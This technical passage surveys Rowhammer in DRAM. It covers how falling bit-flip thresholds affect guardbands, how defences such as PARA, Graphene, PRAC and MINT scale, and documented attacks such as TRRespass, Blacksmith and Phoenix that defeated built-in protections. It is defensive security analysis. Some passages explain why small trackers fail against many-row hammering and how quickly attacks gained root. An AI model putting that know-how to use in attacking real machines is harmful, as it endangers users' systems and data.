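Suppose the lowest measured threshold in the bank is 5,000 and another row measured 5,400. If that row's threshold falls by a factor of 1.2, the row fails at 4,500. A defence set to 5,000 acts too late, but one with a 20% guardband acts at 4,000 and protects the row. If the threshold instead falls by a factor of 1.5, the row fails at 3,600, and protecting it takes a larger guardband, such as 30%, which lowers the setting to 3,500.

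On-die ECC corrects a single flipped bit in a 128-bit word, so an uncorrectable error requires at least two flips in the same word. In the model, flips occur at random positions within the failing row. A row of 65,536 bits has 512 such words, so two flips have a 1 in 512 chance of landing in the same word. Five flips form ten pairs, which raises the chance to about 2%. A program that keeps returning to vulnerable rows has many chances to produce such a pair.

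Bostancı and colleagues ran a million simulations for each guardband, and each simulation covered up to 52 simulated days. The last column shows the results with a profiler that keeps measuring thresholds while the memory is in use.

| Guardband | Setting for a measured minimum of 5,000 | Banks with an uncorrectable error | With continuous profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | over 99.9% | 6.2% |
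| 15% | 4,250 | 88.0% | – |
| 20% | 4,000 | 66.8% | 0.67% |
| 30% | 3,500 | 24.0% | – |
| 40% | 3,000 | 4.0% | – |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.5% | 0.002% |

Without a guardband or a profiler, the first uncorrectable error came after 8.5 minutes on average. In that time, the simulated program hammered each row only a few dozen times.

Several of the model's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Thresholds only drift downwards, although real ones also rise, and every row has already drifted when the simulation starts. Unlike ordinary software, the simulated program does nothing except hammer one random victim row after another, each time up to the defence's setting. Nothing scrubs the memory, so flipped bits stay wrong. However, an attacker who knew the weakest rows could do more damage than this program, which picks its victims at random.

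The figures of 8.5 minutes and 14,200 hours differ by a factor of about 100,000, mostly because the two models treat drift and the location of flips differently. *DiscoRD* allows only as many flips as the researchers saw in a single pass and scatters them across the whole memory, so two rarely fall in the same word. *HARE* gives each of the 65,536 rows its own drift, occasionally a very large one, and places each row's flips within that row.

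Direct tests are closer to the milder model. In their 2025 study, Olgun and colleagues measured the threshold of each of 50 rows per module five times and took the lowest value. They then tested the rows 10,000 times at hammer counts below that value. At 10% below, up to five different cells flipped in one row over all the tests, but never two in the same word of a standard error-correcting code. At larger margins, no row had more than one cell that flipped. These tests covered few rows, so they could easily have missed the extreme rows that cause most failures in *HARE*.

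The 8.5 minutes are therefore better understood as a stress-test result than as a forecast for a working machine. The effect of the guardband is more informative. Raising it from 20% to 50% reduces failures by a factor of more than 100 under the same assumptions, but even a 50% guardband, which halves the setting, does not eliminate them. Lower settings also slow the memory down.

### Measuring thresholds while the memory is in use

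A profiler could allow a smaller guardband by finding drifted rows before they cause errors. The profiler in *HARE* shortens the pause between closing one aggressor row and opening the other to 9 ns, less than the standard allows, which makes each hammer both quicker and more harmful. At 4,000 hammers, a measurement takes 31.2% less time. The shorter pause also lowers a module's measured minimum threshold by 21.7% on average, which gives the defence a built-in guardband.

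The faster method works because it finds mostly the same weak rows as normal hammering. In all 25 DDR4 modules, the row that was weakest under normal hammering was among the weakest 3.4% under the faster method. A more precise version of the profiler uses the faster method to select candidate rows, then measures them again with normal timing. This version reacts more slowly, and about 8% of the simulated banks still failed without a guardband, compared with 6.2% for the simpler version.

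In the simulation, the simpler profiler tests one row every 6.75 ms and covers the whole bank in 7.4 minutes. The model makes profiling easier than it is on real chips, because each row drifts once, before the simulation begins, and a single measurement reveals its new threshold. In the repeated measurements on real chips, thresholds changed almost every time, and a row could reach its lowest value once in 1,000 attempts. A profiler that measured such a row at any other time would record too high a value. The 6.2% and 0.67% in the table are therefore probably too optimistic for these rows.

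### Comparing minima from different generations

Untested rows are only one reason why a published minimum is an upper bound on the true one. Testing more temperatures or patterns, or repeating the test more often, can also lower the minimum but never raise it. A comparison between two generations is therefore fair only if researchers tested both about equally thoroughly. Testing the newer chips more thoroughly accounts for part of the apparent fall, while testing them less thoroughly, as with the 128 rows per module in the DDR5 experiment, makes them look stronger than they are.

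Small differences between minimum thresholds, such as those between Micron's or Samsung's latest DDR4 revisions, mean little, because repeating the same test on one bank can give results that differ by about as much.

The large falls are much harder to attribute to random variation over time. The threshold fell from 69,200 hammers in old DDR3 to 4,800 in LPDDR4, so the older figure would have to be more than 14 times too high for variation to explain the drop. Even the most variable row changed only by a factor of 3.5, and the minimum over many rows varies less. The lowest recorded DDR4 threshold fell from 10,000 to 3,840, a factor of 2.6, also well beyond the variation that *DiscoRD* found in any bank.

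Counts from RowPress or *ScaleDisturb* do not belong on the same trend line as these figures. They are lower partly because the aggressor rows stay open longer, and older chips might also have failed sooner under such patterns. A sound comparison would use the same pattern, open time, temperature, number of rows and number of repetitions for old and new modules. It would also use the count at which, say, the weakest 1% of rows fail, since a single erratic row can change the minimum but hardly affects that count.

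## How a defence's settings depend on the threshold

Every defence against Rowhammer has a setting that its designer calculated from a threshold, such as the length of the refresh window or the count at which a row's neighbours get an extra refresh. If chips get weaker and the setting stays the same, the defence may act too late or not at all.

Suppose an engineer in 2014 configured a defence for chips that fail after 139,000 activations, and the machine later receives chips that fail after a total of 9,600, like the weakest chip of 2020. The kind of defence determines how badly the old setting fails and how much overhead a new one adds.

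### Refreshing every row more often

The simplest defence is to refresh all rows so often that an attacker never has time for enough activations. The longest safe window is then roughly

window = threshold in total activations × time per activation.

At 50 ns per activation, an attacker takes 7 ms to reach a threshold of 139,000 activations, so the controller has to refresh about nine times as often as usual. Reaching a threshold of 9,600 takes only 0.48 ms. A complete round of refreshes took 1.3 ms in the DDR3 chips of 2014, so the controller couldn't finish one in that time.

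The formula is slightly too strict, because an attacker cannot hammer a bank while it is refreshing. Excluding the 1.3 ms of refreshing from the attacker's time allows a window of 1.8 ms, but the bank then spends 73% of its time refreshing. Larger chips take longer to refresh. Qureshi and colleagues list 410 ns per refresh command for a 32 Gb DDR5 chip, or 3.4 ms per round, which raises the share to 88%.

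Kim, Patel and colleagues set the window to the hammer count multiplied by the activation time and concluded that the method does not work below 32,000 hammers. Their rule is twice as strict as double-sided hammering requires, since one hammer takes two activations. At 32,000 hammers, it gives a window of 1.6 ms, and refreshing would take 1.3 ms of that even at the speed of the old DDR3 chips.

Faster refresh was already unattractive in 2014. The most vulnerable modules needed a refresh window of 8.2 ms, which would have raised the share of time spent on refresh from 1.4–4.5% to 11–35%.

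### Refreshing neighbours at random

The 2014 study instead recommended PARA (probabilistic adjacent row activation), which needs no counters. Each time a row closes, the controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability p, and either neighbour is equally likely. A given neighbour therefore misses out with probability 1 − p/2. The choices are independent, so the chance that it gets no refresh during N activations is

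(1 − p/2)^N ≈ e^(−pN/2).

In double-sided hammering, N is the total for both aggressors, because activating either one can trigger a refresh of the row between them.

The 2014 study worked through examples with p = 0.001. The table adds the two thresholds of 139,000 and 9,600 to its figures.

| Total activations before a flip | Chance that the victim gets no refresh |
|---|---|
| 139,000 | 6 × 10⁻³¹ |
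| 100,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 50,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 9,600 | 0.8% |

The threshold is an exponent in the probability that the defence fails, so a 14.5-fold fall makes a practically impossible failure common. An attacker can fit about 133 runs of 9,600 activations into each window, and each run has a 0.8% chance of causing a failure, so the attacker can expect roughly one failure per window.

This estimate still understates PARA's failures. It divides the window into fixed runs, but every refresh of the victim starts a new run immediately. With p = 0.001, that happens once in 2,000 activations on average, or about 640 times in a window of 1.28 million. Counting all of these runs gives about five expected failures. *HiRA* (2022) criticises the original formula for ignoring these new runs by assuming that an attacker hammers a row just often enough and then stops. According to *Enabling Efficient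 and Scalable DRAM Read Disturbance Mitigation via New Experimental Insights* (2024), settings from the original formula miss a failure target of 10⁻¹⁵ by a growing margin as the threshold falls. A lower threshold requires a higher p, which ends each run sooner and so gives the attacker more new runs.

To restore the old level of safety, the designer has to keep p × N constant. That means raising p from 0.001 to roughly 0.0145, or from one extra refresh per 1,000 activations to one per 69.

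A chance of 10⁻³⁰ was far more safety than anyone needed, though, so a designer can give some of it up. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, aim for one failure in 10,000 years per bank. In their version, the controller refreshes both neighbours of a selected row, and the rule is

p = 20 ÷ threshold in hammers.

An attacker who hammers from both sides must escape selection in twice that many activations, and the chance of doing so is about e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. For a threshold of 4,800 hammers, p is 1/240. Each neighbour then gets a little over half as many refreshes as it would with the original scheme's p of 0.0145.

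The time these refreshes take depends on how the controller issues them. It doesn't know which rows are physically adjacent, so in DDR5 it uses a command called Directed Refresh Management (DRFM), which tells the chip to refresh the neighbours of a given row. The common form of the command stalls eight banks for 240 ns. Taneja and Qureshi calculate the bandwidth lost when a program activates rows continuously:

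| Threshold in hammers | p | Loss if the command goes out at once | Loss if banks share commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1/200 | 20.9% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 1/150 | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 1/100 | 41.7% | 5.2% |

In the last column, the controller delays the command until the bank has to select another row, which gives other banks time to add their own selections. Both losses double when the threshold halves, but sharing commands reduces them eightfold.

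As the threshold falls, PARA's refresh probability, p, eventually becomes large enough to slow down almost any program. *ABACuS* sets p to 0.034 for a threshold of 1,000 and 0.241 for a threshold of 125, where nearly one activation in four triggers an extra refresh.

### Counting the busiest rows

PARA refreshes rows whether or not anyone is attacking. A controller that counts activations can wait until a row becomes dangerous, but a separate counter for each of millions of rows would take up too much space on the processor. Graphene, a design that many later papers use for comparison, keeps a short table of the busiest rows instead. It uses the Misra–Gries algorithm, a general method for finding frequent items in a long stream:

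1. If the activated row is in the table, its count goes up by one.
2. If it is not, a shared spill counter goes up by one.
3. If the spill counter now exceeds the smallest count in the table, the new row takes over that entry and the two counts swap places.

Each activation adds one to the sum of all the counters. After W activations, the K entries and the spill counter therefore add up to W. The spill counter never stays above any of the K counts, so it is at most W ÷ (K + 1). A row outside the table cannot have had more activations than the spill counter shows. To be sure of catching every row that passes T activations, the table therefore needs

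K > W/T − 1,

which is the condition that *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* gives. *CoMeT* (2024) offers a more intuitive explanation: the number of activations in a window is fixed, so an attacker can bring more rows to a low threshold than to a high one.

T is the count at which the defence refreshes a row's neighbours, and it has to be well below the threshold. The controller clears the table periodically, so an attacker can activate a row almost T times just before the table is cleared and almost T times just after, without triggering a refresh. As *ImPress* (2024) explains, Graphene therefore triggers at half the threshold. If the threshold is the total for two aggressors, T can be at most a quarter of the threshold.

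With 1.28 million activations per window, the two table sizes are:

- for 139,000 total activations: T = 34,750 and K ≈ 37 entries per bank
- for 9,600 total activations: T = 2,400 and K ≈ 533 entries per bank

The old table would not protect the new chip, which fails when each aggressor row has been activated only 4,800 times. Lowering the trigger to 2,400 without adding entries would not be enough. A table of 37 entries is only certain to catch rows with more than about 33,700 activations (1.28 million ÷ 38), so an attacker could avoid detection by spreading the hammering over many rows. A firmware update might change the trigger, but the number of entries is fixed in the hardware. The TRR trackers in DDR4 chips have between 1 and 30 entries, according to Qureshi and colleagues, and attackers have defeated them by hammering many rows.

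DDR5's 32 ms window halves the number of entries, because only half as many activations fit into it. Taneja and Qureshi calculate 312 entries per bank for a threshold of 4,000 hammers, 416 for 3,000 and 623 for 2,000. The largest of these tables takes only 2.3 KB, but the controller has to compare every activated row with all 623 entries at once. This requires content-addressable memory, which uses much more area and power than ordinary memory. Taneja and Qureshi see this requirement as the main reason no manufacturer has adopted full-size tables.

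The tables must be much larger at lower thresholds. *Probabilistic Tracker Management Policies for Low-Cost and Scalable Rowhammer Mitigation* (2024) reports that Graphene needs 5,440 entries per bank at a threshold of 500, or 240 KB for each rank (a group of chips that work together). According to the paper, a searchable table of this size is unlikely to be practical. *ABACuS* lists 21,760 entries for Graphene at a threshold of 125.

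A table adds little delay once it is built. *ImPress* assumes that each trigger refreshes two rows on each side of the aggressor, which takes as long as four activations. Under continuous attack, the loss is 4 activations in every T/2, where T here is the full threshold. This is 0.2% at a threshold of 4,000 and 0.8% at 1,000, far below PARA's losses. A designer can therefore reduce the delay by adding hardware.

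Some designs stop working below a certain threshold. TWiCe, another counter-based defence, keeps its table short by regularly removing rows that receive too few activations to become dangerous. Kim, Patel and colleagues explain that it triggers at a quarter of the hammer threshold and divides that number by the 8,192 refresh intervals in a window to set the cutoff for removing a row. Once the trigger falls below 8,192, the cutoff is less than one activation per interval, and TWiCe must either keep every row that a program has touched or do fractional arithmetic that is too slow. Its lower limit is therefore about 32,768 hammers (4 × 8,192). It could have protected the old DDR3 chips that failed at 69,200 hammers, but not the DDR4 chips that failed at 10,000.

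BlockHammer slows aggressors down instead of refreshing their victims. Halving the number of activations a row is allowed per window doubles the delay between them, and BlockHammer must keep a record of recent activations for that whole delay. Yağlıkçı and colleagues sized its history buffer at 887 entries per rank for a threshold of 32,000, and at 27,800 entries for a much lower threshold.

*SoK* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 48 hardware defences, concludes that area, energy and performance overheads often rise faster than linearly as the threshold falls. The formulas for PARA and counter tables already follow this pattern, because the threshold is in the denominator. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 9,000 hammers makes a table 11% larger, while lowering it from 2,000 to 1,000 doubles its size. A guardband has the same effect as a lower threshold. *An Empirical Framework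 for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) considers a 50% margin for rows that have already flipped a bit. Applying that margin to the whole memory would double both p and K.

### One counter for every row

PRAC stores a counter with every row in the DRAM itself, so it doesn't need a table that grows as the threshold falls. The number of counters depends on the size of the chip and stays the same at lower thresholds. Because each row has its own counter, an attacker can't evict one by hammering many other rows.

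The chip still needs a setting for the count at which it sends its alert, called the back-off threshold. After an alert, the controller may continue for up to 180 ns, long enough for three more activations, and then pauses normal traffic and sends one, two or four RFM commands. *ARTA* (2026) states that the back-off threshold must be lower than the count at which bits flip. For example, an alert at 4,500 activations would come too late for a victim row that fails when each aggressor reaches 3,840.

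The limit also has to allow for many rows reaching it at almost the same time. An attacker can bring many rows close to the limit and then push them over it one after another, so the last rows in the queue collect extra activations while the chip deals with the others. *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the back-off threshold for each target from a security model of QPRAC, a version of PRAC.

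How quickly the chip can refresh victims sets a floor that better counting cannot lower. Qureshi and colleagues analyse an ideal DDR5 chip that counts every activation perfectly but can deal with only one aggressor row per refresh interval. The best attack spreads its activations evenly over 8,192 rows. At each refresh, the chip protects the neighbours of the busiest row, and the attacker drops that row and continues with the rest. With 73 activations per interval, the last two rows reach a count of about

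73 × (1/8,192 + 1/8,191 + … + 1/2) ≈ 627.

Qureshi and colleagues report 623 activations for each of the two aggressors. DDR5 lets the controller postpone up to four refreshes, which raises the figure to 769. PRAC can achieve a lower figure because its alerts let the chip request extra time.

PRAC's main overhead barely depends on the threshold. The chip has to read, increase and rewrite a counter whenever it closes a row, so closing a row takes 36 ns instead of 16. In simulations by Woo and colleagues, this slowed programs by an average of 14% with fast DDR5 memory and 2.2% with the slowest type, even without an attack. They also cite an estimate that the counters and their logic enlarge the core of the chip by about 9%. PRAC can therefore have a higher overhead than other defences at thresholds of several thousand, but its nearly fixed overhead becomes an advantage at very low thresholds.

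### What the 2020 simulations found

Kim, Patel and colleagues used their bench measurements to estimate how much existing defences would slow a computer. They simulated an eight-core processor with DDR4 memory, running 48 mixes of standard benchmark programs with no attack under way. They set PARA's refresh probability high enough to keep the bit error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per hour of continuous hammering.

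The table shows average performance as a share of the same system without a defence. The idealized TWiCe assumes that someone has solved its problems below 32,000 hammers. The ideal mechanism tracks every row's count and refreshes a row only just before it would fail.

| Threshold in hammers | PARA | Idealized TWiCe | Ideal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 92% | – | – |
| 1,024 | 72% | 98% | 99.96% |
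| 256 | 47% | 86% | 97.9% |
| 128 | 20% | 73% | 93.5% |

PARA was the only one of the five existing designs that the researchers could adjust to any threshold. Two others, ProHIT and MRLoc, kept 95% and 100% of normal performance at a threshold of 2,000 hammers. But their inventors had chosen the table sizes and probabilities for that threshold and published no rule for changing them, so nobody could say how much they would slow the system at 1,000, or whether they would still work.

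Most of the loss at 128 hammers came from refreshing rows that were in no danger, as the gap between 20% and 93.5% showed. This left room for better designs, and later work has produced some. The PARA figures also apply only to the 2020 set-up. In 2024 simulations by Qureshi and colleagues, a version of PARA that used DRFM slowed programs by 1.8% at a threshold of about 1,480 and by 8.2% at about 360. The two studies used different programs, memory and failure targets, so the improvement does not come from DRFM alone.

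### Thresholds that newer designs tolerate

Newer designs put the tracker inside the DRAM chip, which has room for only a few bytes per bank. Qureshi and colleagues' MINT stores just one row address. At each refresh, it picks a random number from 1 to 73, because up to 73 activations fit before the next refresh. It records the row activated at that position, then refreshes that row's neighbours. If a program hammers one row without pause, MINT is certain to select that row, so the best attack activates each of 73 rows once per refresh interval.

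The probability of escape follows the same pattern as for PARA. MINT chooses among 74 options, because it reserves one for rows farther from the aggressor. The chance of escaping 2,800 selections is (1 − 1/74)^2,800, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The attacker gets about 5,000 attempts per window, since the attack uses 73 rows and each starts again after a refresh. Each bank would therefore fail about once in several thousand years, in line with the design's target of 10,000 years. The best attack that exploits postponed refreshes raises the limit from 1,400 to 1,482 activations per aggressor.

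Tightening the safety target from one failure per 1,000 years to one per million years only raises the lowest threshold that MINT can handle from 1,400 to 1,640. To handle a chip with half the threshold, however, MINT has to refresh victims about twice as often, and the time for that has to come from RFM commands.

The table lists the lowest thresholds, in hammers, for several settings. The results for RFM every 4 activations and for AutoRFM come from Qureshi, and those for PrISM come from Woo and colleagues.

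| Design | Activations between mitigations | Lowest threshold | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 73 | 1,482 | none |
| MINT with RFM | 32 | 689 | 0.2% |
| MINT with RFM | 16 | 356 | 2.5% |
| MINT with RFM | 4 | 96 | 33% |
| AutoRFM | 4 | 74 | 3.1% |
| PrISM | 72, plus extra on demand | 499 | 0.2% |
| PrISM | 48, plus extra on demand | 249 | 1.5% |

The lowest threshold MINT can protect against is always about 20 to 24 times the number of activations between mitigations. AutoRFM mitigates as often as the most demanding MINT setting but blocks only the subarray that contains the victim rows, so the rest of the bank keeps working. If a program needs a row in the blocked subarray, the controller retries 200 ns later.

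PrISM, the design in *Loaded Dice*, keeps a record of several randomly chosen rows from each of the last few dozen windows. If one of them comes up again, the chip requests an extra mitigation. Ordinary programs seldom cause such repeats, so the usual rate can stay low. However, the record must grow almost 18-fold for a fourfold lower threshold, from 36 entries per bank at a threshold of 975 to 632 at 249. Woo and colleagues also cite analyses of QPRAC and MOAT, two versions of PRAC, that find strong protection at thresholds below 100.

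All these figures are calculated for a design, and they depend on what the chip can do in the time available. MINT protects against thresholds down to 1,482 only if the chip handles one aggressor row at every refresh. If the chip handles one only at every second refresh, that limit rises to 2,700. This would still cover the weakest DDR4 row on record, at 3,840 hammers, but not with a 50% guardband, which lowers the target to 1,920. MINT would meet that target at the full rate.

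Taneja and Qureshi design for a threshold of 3,000 by default, citing a paper on Microsoft's defence, Sigries, which reports that the memory industry does not expect thresholds below a few thousand. Their proposal, FiRM, combines shared counters with random refreshes. The two parts have to share the 3,000 activations, because a row could otherwise receive twice that many. Random refreshes begin only when a row's count reaches 1,250, but the controller clears the counters once per window, so a row can collect 2,500 activations before then. That leaves 500 for the random refreshes, so the refresh probability p has to start at 20 ÷ 500, or 1/25. If they had the full 3,000, 1/150 would be enough.

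The thresholds in the table also assume that aggressor rows close quickly. For rows that stay open, *ImPress* converts the open time into an equivalent number of activations, which a defence can add to its count. With MINT's timings, an opening of 3.9 µs counts as about 81 activations, so the 335 such openings that flipped a bit in HBM2 count as about 27,000. That is close to the 29,183 measured with short openings but slightly lower, so a defence set just below the ordinary threshold could act slightly too late.

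## What machines in use show about installed defences

Bench tests measure memory cells with refresh and built-in defences switched off. A bit flip on a working computer shows that the cells were weak enough to fail and that the defence did not refresh them in time. The best-documented failures of DDR4 and DDR5 result more from gaps in the defence than from lower thresholds, although weaker cells make those gaps easier to exploit.

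### Target Row Refresh in DDR4

Memory makers advertised DDR4 as free of Rowhammer because of TRR. In *TRRespass*, Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) tested 42 DDR4 modules from the three major makers with TRR active. Single-sided and double-sided hammering flipped no bits, but hammering more rows at once flipped bits in 13 modules, including at least two from each maker. A simplified version of the test also flipped bits in five of 13 phones with LPDDR4 or LPDDR4X memory.

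Every module carries a small chip that stores the settings the computer needs to run it. One field gives the number of activations a row can withstand. This field read "unlimited" in 40 of the 42 modules, and 11 of those 40 had bit flips. It read "untested" in the other two, and both had bit flips. The lowest number the field allows is 200,000, so it could not have held a realistic threshold.

At least one Intel server processor from 2013 relied on this field and refreshed a row's neighbours once the row exceeded the stated maximum. That protection stayed off when the field was set to "unlimited". Frigo and colleagues found no Rowhammer defence in the memory controllers of the consumer processors they tested, so those machines depended entirely on TRR inside the memory chips.

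The researchers looked more closely at two of the vulnerable modules on a test bench. One had a threshold of 25,000 hammers, or 50,000 activations in total. Its TRR prevented almost all flips from double-sided hammering. Adding one refresh command to each round of hammering reduced the flips from 2,866 to one. But the logic appeared to track only four rows at a time, or six in the other module. When a program hammered more rows than that, some of their neighbours got no extra refresh.

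These trackers would have been too small even for the chips of 2014. A four-row tracker is guaranteed to be large enough only if five rows cannot all reach the threshold in one refresh window. With 1.28 million activations per window, five rows can each be activated 256,000 times, more than the 139,000 activations that flipped a bit in 2014. Falling thresholds made the shortage worse, because 51 rows can reach a threshold of 25,000 activations in the same window.

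The four-row module was also the oldest of the 42 and had the most flips, 190,037 in the 256 MB that the researchers scanned. A late-2018 module from the same maker had 694, and the maker's other 12 modules had none. The 2018 module refreshed several victim rows at each refresh command, while the older one refreshed only one, so an improved defence probably explains much of the difference. However, the researchers did not compare the two modules' thresholds.

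### How weaker cells magnify a tracker's mistakes

An attack succeeds when the tracker fails to detect the aggressor rows for long enough. On the old DDR3 chips that failed at 69,200 hammers, an attack would have had to run for nearly 890 intervals between refresh commands without triggering an extra refresh. On the weakest recent DDR4 row, which fails at 3,840 hammers, it has to run for only 49.

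Suppose a tracker misses the right row in 90% of intervals, independently each time. The chance of 890 misses in a row is about 10⁻⁴¹, while the chance of 49 is 0.6%. The attacker also gets more attempts, because about 167 runs of 49 intervals fit into one refresh window, compared with nine runs of 890. The same tracker would have protected the old chip for longer than any computer lasts, but it would fail about once per window on the new one.

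Real trackers follow fixed rules, so their misses are rarely random. An attacker who finds an access pattern that the tracker misses can repeat it, and the chance of a miss is then close to 100%. The threshold then mainly determines whether enough activations fit into the available time. A lower threshold leaves the attacker more spare activations to use for getting past the tracker.

### DDR5 and the Phoenix attack

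DDR5 initially seemed much harder to attack. Slides by Jattke (2024) on the ZenHammer attack report bit flips in only one of ten DDR5 modules, on a computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 7700X processor. That module's defence failed badly, with 41,995 flips in a 256 MB scan.

A year later, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, all from SK Hynix. The processor was again a Ryzen 7 7700X. On a production computer with default settings, they gained full administrator rights in as little as 109 seconds. According to Kaspersky's *Phoenix*, the researchers could read and write arbitrary memory with every module, after five seconds to seven minutes. Two other attacks, stealing an encryption key and bypassing Linux's password check for administrators, failed with some modules.

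On-die ECC and TRR were both active. The TRR was more advanced than in DDR4, with far fewer blind spots, and the attack worked only after the researchers had reconstructed how the TRR behaved. This took so much effort that they limited their work to SK Hynix. According to SecurityWeek, they warned that DDR5 from other makers should not be considered safe. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), covers SK Hynix modules made from January 2021 to December 2024.

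Nothing suggests that a fall in the threshold caused this failure. The attack needed DDR5 cells to be vulnerable, but not more vulnerable than DDR4 cells. Jattke (2025), in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, concludes that the two generations are about equally vulnerable, based on two DDR5 modules that Gloor and colleagues measured at 16,000 hammers. Neither module came from SK Hynix, so the 15 SK Hynix modules have no published threshold. If their threshold is similar, about 20 runs fit into a refresh window, compared with 64 for the weakest DDR4 chip of 2020.

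### Why successful attacks do not measure thresholds

Results for both memory types changed sharply whenever researchers found a better attack. *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (Mutlu, Olgun and Yağlıkcı, 2022) reports that Blacksmith, an attack that varies how often it activates each row, flipped bits in all 40 DDR4 modules tested.

| Memory | Attack | Modules with bit flips |
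|---|---|---|
| DDR4 | Single- and double-sided hammering | 0 of 42 |
| DDR4 | TRRespass | 13 of 42 |
| DDR4 | Blacksmith | 40 of 40 |
| DDR5 | ZenHammer | 1 of 10 |
| DDR5 | Phoenix | 15 of 15 |

The first two rows cover the same 42 modules. Only the attack changed, so the rise from 0 to 13 cannot reflect a lower threshold. The other rows cover different sets of modules, and the Phoenix modules all come from one maker.

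A failed attack is very weak evidence about a module's cells. Frigo and colleagues spent just over six hours searching each module for patterns that worked, using 128 neighbouring rows per bank, and then scanned only 256 MB. They suggest that more time or a better search might have revealed flips in the 29 modules where they found none.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on a module's threshold. In two modules with TRR running, bits flipped after about 45,000 activations of each row next to the victim. The modules' thresholds could be several times lower because the attack, unlike a bench test, did not search for the smallest count that flips bits.

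Bench results can also overstate what a program can do on a real machine. The lowest activation counts for RowPress, a few hundred or fewer, require the aggressor row to stay open for several microseconds. *McSee* (Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues, 2025) used an oscilloscope to record the commands between processor and memory while an ordinary PC ran the published RowPress attack. According to its project page, rows stayed open for at most 293 ns. Keeping a row open that long halves the number of activations needed, whereas the original RowPress study reported a 17.6-fold reduction for its most effective pattern. A better attack might keep rows open for longer, so a defence still needs some margin.

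### Ordinary programs with very active rows

Rowhammer can corrupt data without an attacker if normal software activates one row often enough. Citing a study of modern servers, Mutlu and colleagues write that common workloads on them "might already activate individual DRAM rows at rates exceeding the RowHammer threshold".

The fall in thresholds makes it more plausible that a program could hammer a row by accident. The old DDR3 chips needed about 138,400 activations in a 64 ms window, or 11% of the most a bank can perform in that time. A program is unlikely to activate one victim row's neighbours that often by accident, especially as the processor's cache handles most repeated accesses. The weakest recent DDR4 row needs 7,680 activations, or 0.6% of the bank's maximum, which is 60,000 per second for each of its two neighbours.

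A high activation rate does not always flip bits, though. The busy rows have to be next to a weak row, and a row with one busy neighbour takes more activations to flip than a row with two. TRR also works best against the access pattern an ordinary program is most likely to produce, which has a few very active rows and no attempt to hide them. In the 42 DDR4 modules, it stopped every simple hammering pattern.

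Accidental flips are therefore a credible risk on servers, but the claim by Mutlu and colleagues is cautious and concerns activation rates. To show that ordinary programs corrupt data this way, researchers would need records of errors from working servers and evidence that hammering caused them, because leakage, faulty chips and radiation can also flip bits.

### Faster refresh and unused RFM commands

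Makers first responded to Rowhammer by refreshing memory more often, because a firmware update could do that on existing machines. This helped less than they hoped, and in the DDR4 tests at least three modules still had bit flips at twice the normal refresh rate.

Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but reduced performance by 8.4%. This is somewhat surprising, because about 222,000 activations still fit in a third of DDR5's 32 ms refresh window, seven times the 32,000 that flipped a bit in the two modules measured on a PC. Unless SK Hynix's cells are much more resistant than the cells in those modules, the faster refresh probably worked partly by giving TRR more chances to act or by disrupting the attack's timing. If so, a different attack might succeed at the same refresh rate.

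RFM helps a DDR5 chip only if the processor sends the command. Jattke and colleagues saw no RFM commands from any of the three Intel and AMD processors they tested. They report in their abstract that a third of the DDR5 modules they tested require RFM for proper protection, but the figure on the project page is 14%. In either case, some modules were running without a defence that their makers had specified.

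Performance may be one reason. Mutlu and colleagues explain that the controller decides when to send RFM by counting activations for a whole bank, not for each row. A busy but harmless program can therefore trigger the command often, and each command blocks the bank for hundreds of nanoseconds.

Intel's DDR5 processors send refresh commands twice as often as the standard interval of 3.9 µs requires, but each command covers fewer rows, so a given row may not be refreshed more often. A Raptor Lake processor also randomly activated rows next to an aggressor, with a probability of 0.091%, much as PARA does.

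The project page of *McSee* estimates how long this random refresh would protect a chip before an attacker has about a 50% chance of success:

| Threshold in activations | Time to about 50% success |
|---|---|
| 13,200 | under an hour |
| 16,700 | a day |
| 18,800 | a week |

These times fit the exponential formula for PARA. Raising the threshold from 13,200 to 16,700 activations multiplies the time to a successful attack by e^(0.00091 × 3,500), or about 24. Each reduction of about 760 activations halves that time.

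The estimate depends heavily on how activations are counted. The two DDR5 modules with a published threshold failed at 16,000 activations of each aggressor row. If the table's thresholds are also counts per aggressor row, the random refresh would protect the modules for about half a day. If they are totals across both aggressor rows, the modules' threshold is 32,000 and the same defence would last about 3,000 years. Neither figure is a forecast for a real PC, where TRR inside the chip provides further protection.

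### AMD's change to DDR5 refresh

In response to the 2024 attack, AMD recommended using error-correcting memory, raising the refresh rate above normal and not postponing refreshes. It referred questions about a particular module's susceptibility to the maker of the memory or the system.

AMD changed its firmware after the Phoenix attack. Vulners' *Phoenix* (2025), a database entry, dates AMD's notice to 15 September 2025, and SecurityWeek reported new firmware for client machines at about the same time. In October 2026, another report said that the protection had become the default on a number of boards for Ryzen processors. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, describes the new setting, Mixed Refresh Mode, and cites AMD's notice to confirm that it defends against Rowhammer.

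The mode combines normal refresh with other kinds, each with its own timing setting. Some owners had manually shortened the normal refresh time to make their memory faster. The new mode also uses the other settings, and if those are too short, programs can crash or the computer may fail to initialise its memory properly. Some ready-made overclocking profiles can fail for the same reason. Wccftech describes what appears to be the same change and links it to several firmware versions from 1.2.8.0 onwards, so it probably reached users over several releases.

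How much the change reduces speed is unknown. PC Games Hardware, the magazine whose report Antipov draws on, published no measurements of its own. The 8.4% loss comes from tripling the refresh rate and does not apply to Mixed Refresh Mode. The article also reports no test of whether the new mode stops Phoenix.

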